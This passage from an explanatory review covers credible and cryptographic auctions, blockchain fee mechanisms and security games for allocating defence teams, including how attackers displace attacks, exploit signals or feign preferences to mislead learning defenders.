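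The condition fails when very high values are too common. If doubling a value makes it four times as rare, Ferreira and Weinberg prove that, with ten bidders, a fine of 160,000 times the minimum price is enough to keep honest revenue within 1% of the best that cheating could earn. If doubling a value makes it only twice as rare, no fine works. An auctioneer can place ten fake bids very far apart, open those below the real bid, and earn at least 9.8 times the honest revenue from a single bidder. Losses from attacks may well follow such a pattern, with many small losses and a few enormous ones.

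Later designs cover more cases. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) handles any distribution for which the most profitable price is finite. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) studies auctions in which any bidder can send a message to all the others, so the auctioneer no longer controls what bidders hear.

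*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes an extension by Ganesh and Zhang to auctions with several winners. The extension works if the possible groups of winners form a *matroid*, as they do when two identical teams are available and each site wants one. It fails in general for other structures, such as when one site needs both teams and two others need one each.

The two-round auction would raise two more concerns for a defence planner. A unit that loses its radio link between the rounds can't open its commitment and owes the fine, so an enemy could trigger the fine by jamming the link. Every bidder has also seen every bid by the end of the auction.

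### Computing on bids that nobody can read

Naor and colleagues' design keeps the bids secret even after the auction. It divides the work between the auctioneer and an *auction issuer*, typically an established company that supplies software to many auctioneers.

1. The bidders send encrypted bids to the auctioneer.
2. The issuer writes the auction rules as a circuit of simple logical operations and replaces every 0 and 1 in it with a random code.
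3. Through a technique called oblivious transfer, the auctioneer gets the code for each binary digit of each bid. The auctioneer doesn't learn which digit the code represents, and the issuer doesn't learn which code the auctioneer received.
4. The auctioneer runs the scrambled circuit. A table signed by the issuer translates the codes for the winner and the price, but no others.

The auctioneer learns that the port won and owes 7, but not that it bid 9 or that the 7 came from the substation. Bidders can check the result against the issuer's table, because the auctioneer can't produce a valid output code without running the circuit. They can also confirm from a signed list that their bids counted.

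A corrupt issuer might write a circuit that always favours one bidder. To guard against this, the auctioneer can ask for several copies of the circuit, unscramble half of them to inspect the rules, and run the rest. The overhead is modest, as a circuit for 1,000 bidders and a million possible bids takes up about 6 megabytes. The same design can run a VCG auction if the calculation fits in a circuit of reasonable size.

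All this protection disappears if the auctioneer and the issuer collude. An auctioneer acting alone can still enter a false bidder, but it can't see the other bids. If the false bidder bids 8 and the port has bid 7.5, the auctioneer loses the sale.

### The Danish sugar-beet auction

The first large practical use of such methods was a market on 14 January 2008 for contracts to grow sugar beets. The EU had cut its support for beet farming, and Danish farmers needed a way to transfer contracts to those who could use them most profitably. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues explain in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* why it was hard to find an auctioneer. Bids reveal a farmer's productivity and finances, and the farmers had to negotiate with Danisco, the only company in Denmark that processed beets. But Danisco administered the contracts and held some as security for debts, so the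 auction could not exclude it. Hiring a trusted consultancy would have been very expensive.

Instead, Danisco, the beet growers' association and a research project each ran a server. The farmers' software split every number into three shares. To share the number 7, for example, it could pick the slope 5 at random and send the servers the values of *7 + 5x* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the 7. The real system uses remainders after division by a large prime, which makes every share value equally likely, so a single share reveals nothing about the number.

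The servers can add numbers without seeing them. If another farmer's 4 is split into the shares 7, 10 and 13, each server adds its two shares to get 19, 27 or 35. These lie on the line *11 + 8x*, so the total is 11.

Each farmer stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. The servers compared total supply with total demand at the middle of the price range, discarded half of the range, and repeated this about 12 times to find the price at which supply and demand matched. The auction had 1,229 bidders and transferred about 25,000 tons of production rights. Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008) reports some 2,400 bids. About 80% of the farmers surveyed said that keeping their bids confidential was important to them.

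A server could read the bids only by cooperating with one of the other two. The system also relied on all three servers to follow the protocol and on the farmers not to tamper with their software. Bogetoft and colleagues considered this reasonable because none of the three organisations seriously suspected the others of an active attack. The assumption would be weak in defence, where an intruder who took over one server could send false numbers and corrupt the result.

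Secrecy did not make the auction fully truthful either, because a farmer selling a large share of the contracts could raise the price by offering fewer. With over a thousand bidders, however, most had little influence on the price.

### Fee auctions on blockchains

A *blockchain* is a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together. For each new batch of transactions, or *block*, one participant, the block producer, decides which transactions to include. Users bid fees for inclusion, so the producer runs an auction among strangers and may keep the proceeds. In a second-price auction, it could raise the price by inventing a bid, or by asking a losing user to bid more and sharing the extra revenue with them.

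*Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung and Shi, 2021) builds on work by the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden and sets out three requirements. Users should do best by bidding honestly, the producer should do best by following the rules, and no coalition of the producer and some users should gain by cheating.

Ethereum, a major blockchain, comes close to meeting all three requirements. Under its rules, known as EIP-1559, the system posts a price and destroys the payments. A fake bid then costs the producer money and earns nothing, and colluding users have no proceeds to share. Roughgarden showed that the rules meet them all as long as the block has room for everyone who accepts the price. When it doesn't, users compete by offering the producer tips, as in a first-price auction, and honest bidding is no longer best. About 2.3% of Ethereum's blocks were full in early 2024,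 according to *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung, Roughgarden and Shi, 2024).

Chung and Shi prove that no better rule can close this gap. If space is limited, any mechanism that is truthful for users and withstands collusion between the producer and a single user must leave every block empty. The simplest version of the proof, without randomness, has two steps:

1. The producer's revenue must be zero. In a truthful auction, a winner pays the lowest bid that would have won, so raising a winning bid costs the winner nothing. If it changed the producer's revenue, the two could choose the most profitable bid and split the gain. The same applies to a losing bid that still loses. Revenue can't jump at the point where a bid starts to win either, because a user there hardly cares about winning. No bid can therefore affect revenue, and lowering them all to zero shows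 that the revenue is zero.
2. Suppose that someone wins with a bid of 5. Now add more users with values of 6 than the block can hold, so that at least one of them loses. The producer can have that user bid 5, ignore the other newcomers, and recreate the original auction. The user wins a place worth 6 for at most 5, and the producer loses nothing because its revenue is always zero. The two have gained by colluding.

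Roughgarden asked whether a weaker protection was possible, in which the producer and all the users together can't gain at the system's expense. Chung and colleagues showed in 2024 that it isn't, even for truthful mechanisms that use randomness.

One solution is to include the costs of cheating that these models leave out. On some blockchains a user can't withdraw a losing bid, so it may win a place in a later block. Chung and Shi's *burning second-price auction* relies on this risk. Suppose a block has three places, the bids are 9, 7 and 4, and only the top two transactions are confirmed. Each of those two users pays 4, and the producer keeps 4 of the total and destroys the other 4. If the third user raised the bid to 6, the producer would earn 2 more, but the user might later pay 6 for a transaction worth 4.

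Protection against larger groups sharply reduces the number of bids the auction can confirm. To withstand ten colluding users when overbidding costs half as much as in the worst case, the auction would take the top 100 bids and confirm only five of them, chosen at random.

The producer can also make threats outside the blockchain. Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg (2024), in *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, point out that under EIP-1559 the producer could announce that it will leave out anyone who doesn't pay it privately. When blocks aren't full, the rules give the producer no fee revenue, so it would lose nothing by carrying out the threat, even if everyone ignored it.

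Encrypting bids can prevent some cheating by the auctioneer. In the cryptographic second-price auction that Ganesh and colleagues analyse, the auctioneer, called the producer, sets a minimum price but can't read the bids. Users do best by bidding honestly, and the producer can't earn more through private threats than by choosing the best minimum. But a producer and a user who pool their profits can still gain by cheating. Ganesh and colleagues prove that no useful mechanism can prevent both threats and collusion while still giving users and producers reason to be honest, even with unlimited space. A designer therefore has to decide which of the two is the greater danger.

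### Which of these suit defence

First-price and ascending auctions are common in commerce, and EIP-1559 runs on Ethereum. The Danish system was used to trade farm contracts. Ferreira and Weinberg give proofs but no working system. None of these works reports a use in allocating defence resources.

Headquarters could borrow the simplest idea from Ethereum, without any cryptography, by cancelling the points that units pay and giving the auctioneer a fixed fee. The auctioneer would then earn nothing by inventing a bid of 8.9. This wouldn't stop bribes, or an intruder who takes over the auctioneer's computer to send the team to the wrong place. Credibility doesn't cover the intruder, because it is defined for an auctioneer who wants revenue. Even in a first-price auction, an intruder could tell the port that someone had outbid it and send the team to the warehouse.

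But headquarters, unlike an auctioneer on a blockchain, knows who its bidders are. Ferreira and Weinberg avoid older cryptographic protocols that need verified identities, since an online auctioneer can create thousands of fake bidders. A headquarters with three sites can give each a digital signature and publish the list. The auctioneer then can't invent a bidder, and if the sites open their signed commitments to one another, each can check who should have won. If the sites must not see one another's bids, they would need a hidden computation like Naor and colleagues', split between two organisations that are unlikely to collude.

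## How attackers respond to the mechanism

An auction can help an attacker even when the bidders and auctioneer are honest. Some attackers bid, as they do when a server gives out places in its queue in exchange for computation, but most do not. They see where the defence teams go and then choose a target.

### When protection moves the attack

Suppose headquarters has one team and two sites, a port and a fuel depot. A successful attack costs $10 million at the port and $20 million at the depot. The attacker wants publicity, and values success at 6 at the port and 4 at the depot. The team stops any attack on the site it is guarding, and the attacker then gets nothing. He knows how the team divides its time, but not where it will be on a given day.

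| Team's time | Attacker's expected gain at the port | Attacker's expected gain at the depot | Target | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team | 6 | 4 | Port | $10 million |
| All at the port | 0 | 4 | Depot | $20 million |
| All at the depot | 6 | 0 | Port | $10 million |
| 60% port, 40% depot | 2.4 | 2.4 | Port | $4 million |

In the last row the attacker is indifferent, and a tiny shift in coverage steers him to the port.

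Suppose headquarters auctions the team to one site at the second-highest bid, and each manager bids the loss the team would prevent at current risks. The port manager expects an attack and bids $10 million. The depot manager expects none and bids zero, so the port gets the team for free. The attack then moves to the depot and the total loss doubles, even though both managers bid honestly and the team went to the site with the highest bid.

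A depot manager who foresaw this would bid $20 million to keep the team away from the port. He would win and pay $10 million, but the team would prevent nothing because the attack would still hit the port.

The VCG mechanism can find the 60/40 split if headquarters asks each manager for the loss from a successful attack and works out the attacker's response itself. The depot then pays $4 million, because without the depot the port would have had the team full time and lost nothing. The depot manager would rather headquarters had no team, but he still joins because the attacker would target the depot if he stayed out. In the security tax schemes, by contrast, firms could gain by staying out. This use of VCG works only if headquarters knows what the attacker wants, and none of the bidders can be relied on to know that.

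*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) studies a defender who doesn't know the attacker's preferences. The defender sometimes does best to leave a site undefended, and sometimes prefers a site to stay more vulnerable even when reducing the risk would cost nothing. In the example, if headquarters had no team, a free wall that made the port impregnable would double headquarters' loss. Headquarters would also do better to leave a disused lighthouse undefended if attackers valued it highly and headquarters didn't.

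Their earlier draft, *Choosing What to Protect* (2005), describes displacement as a negative externality, so defenders acting separately may buy too much protection. Suppose an attacker will strike the weaker of two otherwise identical warehouses, or either one at random if they are equally strong. A successful attack costs the owner $10,000. A fence costs $3,000 and cuts the chance that an attack succeeds from 100% to 90%.

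| | Cost to the first owner | Cost to the second owner |
|---|---|---|
| Neither buys a fence | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Only the first buys one | $3,000 | $10,000 |
| Both buy one | $7,500 | $7,500 |

Each owner is better off with a fence whatever the other does, but together they end up $5,000 worse off. A regulator should tax these fences rather than subsidise them. This fits Bier and colleagues' finding that the defender prefers to allocate resources centrally.

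Central allocation still depends on local agencies' reports, and Samuel and Guikema warn that the agencies can exploit this. Even when the reports are honest, a problem arises if attackers move to another area, because each agency counts only the losses in its own.

These theorems don't show how much attacks shift between targets in practice. The example assumes that the attacker can switch sites freely. If he could not reach the depot, a full-time team at the port would save the whole $10 million. Airports and ports use schedules based on security games, but attacks there are too rare to show whether the schedules prevent attacks or move them elsewhere.

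### When protection stops the attack altogether

The attacker can also stay at home. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, points out that the standard model can include this option as a dummy target. Let *G* be the attacker's gain from success at a site, *P* his loss if the team catches him, and *c* the site's coverage. If staying at home is worth zero, he leaves the site alone when

*(1 − c)G − cP ≤ 0*, which is the same as *c ≥ G/(G + P)*

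This has to hold at every site he could attack, or he will attack one where it doesn't. In the example of the port and the depot, he faced no penalty for being caught, so only full-time protection at both sites would have deterred him. With a penalty of 6, the port needs 50% coverage and the depot 40%, so one team can deter every attack with a tenth of its time to spare. With a penalty of 3, they need 67% and 57%, which is too much for one team. One team is enough if the penalty is at least about 4.9.

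Deterring attacks takes many teams when there are many sites. With fifty sites like the port and a penalty of 6, headquarters would need 25 teams. In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, Powell (2007) therefore also considers border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect all the sites when they succeed. If a border check stopped a quarter of attackers before they reached either the port or the depot, the expected loss under the 60/40 split would fall from $4 million to $3 million, and neither site would become more attractive relative to the other.

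Cremonini and Nizovtsev (2009), in *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers*, show in a model of computer security that well-protected targets can deter attackers by signalling their strength. The attackers in the model want money and turn to less-protected targets. A firm that advertises its defences may therefore displace attacks onto its competitors. Once every strong firm advertises, attackers can assume that firms that don't are weak.

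### Attackers with limited budgets

An attacker may also have to choose how much to spend on each way in. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, start from a classical game in which a system has *n* entry points. The defender keeps the attacker out only by spending at least as much as he does at every one of them. Both sides randomise, with average budgets of *X* for the defender and *Y* for the attacker. If *α = nY/X*, the defender's chance of success in equilibrium is

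*1 − α/2* when *α ≤ 1*, and *1/(2α)* when *α > 1*

A defender with a budget of 100 facing an attacker with a budget of 10 succeeds 75% of the time if there are five entry points, but only 25% of the time if there are twenty. The defender has to cover every entry point, while the attacker can put everything into one chosen at random.

The 2026 paper adds defences that work against more than one type of attack. Suppose the attacker spends 5 on phishing and 45 on malware, and the defender has two teams with budgets of 30 each. According to the paper's formulas, the defender succeeds 30% of the time if each team can handle only one type of attack, and 37.5% if both can handle either type. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn prove that their answer is exact for two types of attack. For more than two types, they prove upper and lower limits, which coincided in their numerical tests.

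### When the guards reveal a weakness

So far the attacker has known as much about the sites as headquarters does. But headquarters may know that a site has a broken gate when the attacker does not, and the attacker may learn it by watching where the guards go. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, models this as a signalling game, in which one side's actions can reveal what it knows. Headquarters knows how vulnerable each site is and allocates resources first, and the attacker sees the allocation before striking. Extra resources reduce the damage at a weak site, but may also reveal to the attacker that it is weak.

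For example, suppose one of two pumping stations has a faulty gate, and the attacker doesn't know which. A successful attack on either costs $10 million. Without guards, an attack succeeds 80% of the time at the weak station and 40% at the sound one. Headquarters has one guard team, whose effect at a station is proportional to the time it spends there. The attacker understands how headquarters decides to divide the team's time.

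| What a full-time team would do | Expected loss if the team splits its time evenly | Expected loss under the best split that favours the weak station |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chance of success from 80% to 60% at the weak station, or from 40% to 0 at the sound one | $4.5 million | $6 million |
| Cut it from 80% to 20% at the weak station, or from 40% to 20% at the sound one | $4 million | $3.5 million |

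The attacker can't learn which station is weak from an even split, so he picks one at random. In the first case, the weak station is still the better target even when the team is there full-time, and the team's presence shows him which station to attack. In the second, the team can spend three-quarters of its time at the weak station and reduce the attacker's chances of success to 35% at both stations, so knowing which is weak no longer helps him.

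Powell's general result follows the same pattern. Hiding a site's vulnerability usually matters more than reducing it when an extra guard does no more good at a weaker site than at a stronger one. The defender should then *pool*, allocating its resources the same way however vulnerable each site is. If extra guards do more good at weaker sites, reducing the vulnerability may matter more.

This is a problem for a mechanism that acts on honest reports. Suppose that headquarters auctions the team in the first case, and each manager, thinking an attack on either station equally likely, bids the amount by which the team would reduce the expected loss. The weak station's manager bids $1 million and the sound station's manager bids $2 million, because the team does more good at the sound station. The attacker sees the team at the sound station, infers that the other station has the faulty gate,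 and attacks it with an 80% chance of success. The expected loss is $8 million, compared with $6 million if there were no team and the attacker chose at random.

Encrypting the bids wouldn't help, because the attacker can see the guards. Headquarters could promise to split the team evenly whatever it learns. That would make honesty easy, but headquarters would then have no reason to ask about weaknesses before placing the team, and not asking may make the promise easier to keep. Honest reports would still be useful for measures the attacker can't see, such as quietly repairing the gate.

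### Attackers who act out of character

A defender who doesn't know what an attacker wants can try to learn it from his behaviour. Several algorithms do this by trying different patrols and recording which target the attacker chooses each time. They assume that he always chooses the target he really prefers.

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, show how an attacker can exploit this by imitating someone with different preferences. In their example, rangers can patrol one of two areas while a poacher raids one. Prices for wildlife products vary, so there are two equally likely kinds of season:

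| | Poacher's gain from a successful raid on area 1 | Poacher's gain from a successful raid on area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven season | 3 | 1/3 |
| Even season | 1 | 1 |

The poacher loses 1 if the rangers catch him. The rangers lose 1 if he succeeds, and they gain 1 for catching him in area 1 and 0.99 for catching him in area 2. Only the poacher knows which kind of season it is.

In an uneven season, the rangers' best plan is to spend three-quarters of their time in area 1. The poacher then raids area 1, with an expected payoff of 0 for the poacher and 0.5 for the rangers. In an even season, the rangers split their time equally and both sides have an expected payoff of 0. To find out which season it is, the rangers could spend 60% of their time in area 1 and see which area the poacher raids. An honest poacher would raid area 1 in an uneven season and area 2 in an even one.

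In an uneven season, the poacher can therefore raid area 2 during the test, although his average payoff is 0.8 lower than if he raided area 1. The rangers conclude that the season is even and split their time equally. From then on he raids area 1, and his expected payoff is 1 each time instead of 0, while the rangers' expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.

Gan and colleagues' remedy is for the rangers to fix a menu of patrols in advance, with one entry for each kind of season. The rangers keep the same plans, except that they spend very slightly more time in area 1 when the season looks even. A poacher in a truly even season then prefers area 2. A poacher who is only pretending must also raid area 2 to avoid giving himself away, which loses him 1/3 on average, so he does better by behaving honestly.

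| Situation | Rangers' average payoff over both kinds of season |
|---|---|
| The poacher never lies | 0.25 |
| The poacher lies and the rangers believe him | 0 |
| The rangers use the best single plan for both kinds of season | 0 |
| The rangers use the menu | 0.2475 |

The menu is a truthful mechanism in which the attacker is the participant and reports his type through his behaviour. But the revelation principle doesn't fully apply, because the outcome for each report must be one that an attacker who really is of that type would accept. The defender can therefore sometimes do better by letting some attackers lie about their type.

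Finding the best menu, even approximately, is NP-hard when there are many types of attacker. The problem becomes tractable if there are only a few types, or if the menu must make honest reporting worthwhile and the defender may choose at random between several outcomes for each report.

A companion paper by Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, shows that a defender may learn little from a dishonest attacker. Suppose one guard protects sites A and B, and the defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either. The attacker gains 3 from success at A, 1 from success at B, and nothing if he fails. Against an honest attacker, the guard spends three-quarters of the time at A. He still attacks A, and the defender's expected loss is 0.25. If the attacker instead behaves as though both sites were worth 1 to him, the defender learns to split the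 guard's time equally. The attacker's expected gain then doubles from 0.75 to 1.5, and the defender's expected loss doubles to 0.5.

The even split is the defender's *maximin strategy*, the plan that does best against the worst possible attacker. The paper proves that an attacker who can imitate any type can always get the best possible result by leading the defender to a maximin strategy. The defender could have computed this plan without knowing anything about the attacker, so learning gave no benefit.

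Here too, the defender can remove the attacker's incentive to lie by departing slightly from the learned plan. If the defender lowers B's coverage to 49% whenever the learned plan is an even split, an attacker who pretends to value the sites equally must attack B. His expected payoff is then 0.51, less than the 0.75 he would get by being honest.

Gan and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds the best policy of this kind for any finite list of attacker types. The best policy maximises the worst-case ratio of what the defender gets to what she would get if attackers were honest. When the range of types is unlimited or unknown, they propose steering the attacker at random among the targets he supposedly likes equally, with higher probabilities for those the defender prefers, so that a liar can't count on being steered to the target he really wants.

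How much a defender loses by ignoring deception is less clear. In general games the loss can be almost total, but in both papers' simulations of random games the average loss was usually small. In the second paper it became large when the games included an attacker whose gains were exactly the defender's losses, because other attackers could then imitate him. An enemy whose main aim is to do harm would be close to that type, so the larger losses may be more relevant to security.

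Both papers also assume that the attacker keeps up his pretence for as long as the defender uses the learned plan. *Manipulating a Learning Defender* leaves out losses during the learning period. With many poachers, each would bear the losses from his own misleading raids while all benefited, so lying may suit a single organised group better. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) studies which plan would suit the attacker best among those he can induce the defender to learn.

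### Informants who have their own interests

A defender can ask people who know about an attacker's plans instead of inferring those plans from the attacker's behaviour. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *When to Follow the Tip*, add a third player to the security game, an informant who can observe a coming attack and report it. The informant has a private type that determines what he wants. For example, a villager might want the poaching to stop, or he might want to protect a poacher who is his cousin.

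Suppose one team of rangers covers four areas, so a random patrol catches the poacher 25% of the time. An informant knows where the poacher will go and may have a stake in the raid. The rangers pay $100 if a tip leads to an arrest. An informant who would lose $60 from the arrest tells the truth, but one who would lose $150 names the wrong area. A hacker who can either report a software flaw or sell it faces a similar choice.

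If the rangers always follow tips, they catch the poacher whenever the informant is honest. They should therefore follow tips if more than a quarter of informants are honest, and otherwise patrol at random. Avoiding the named area would work only until dishonest informants noticed and started to name the area where the poacher would be.

A higher reward can make more informants honest. If 60% of them would lose $60 by being honest and 40% would lose $150, raising the reward from $100 to $160 increases the arrest rate from 60% to 100%. The average payment per raid rises from $60 to $160, so each extra arrest costs $250.

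In Shen and colleagues' model, the defender decides in advance how patrols will respond to the informant. There may be infinitely many types of informant, but they prove that a finite, exponentially large number of patrol strategies is enough. They then prove that the defender loses nothing by using a number that grows only linearly, which lets standard linear programming find the best plan in a reasonable time. Their experiments test the algorithm and the effect of a strategic informant.

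Poachers may find out that the rangers have informants. If tips draw the patrols to area 1, a poacher who expects this will go to area 2. The informants then report area 2, and a poacher who expects that may go back to area 1. In *Green Security Game with Community Engagement*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2020) classify attackers by how many steps of this reasoning they follow. They give methods for choosing informants and patrols against attackers who stop after a fixed number of steps, and a separate method for attackers who never stop. A defender who ignores the possibility that attackers know about the informants can do worse as a result.

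Villagers can also join the patrols. *Improving Community-Participated Patrol for Anti-Poaching* describes how to plan such patrols and includes a case study of a protected tiger habitat in Northeast China. The case study is more realistic than a test on random games, but showing that tips or volunteers reduce poaching would require comparing actual poaching with and without them.
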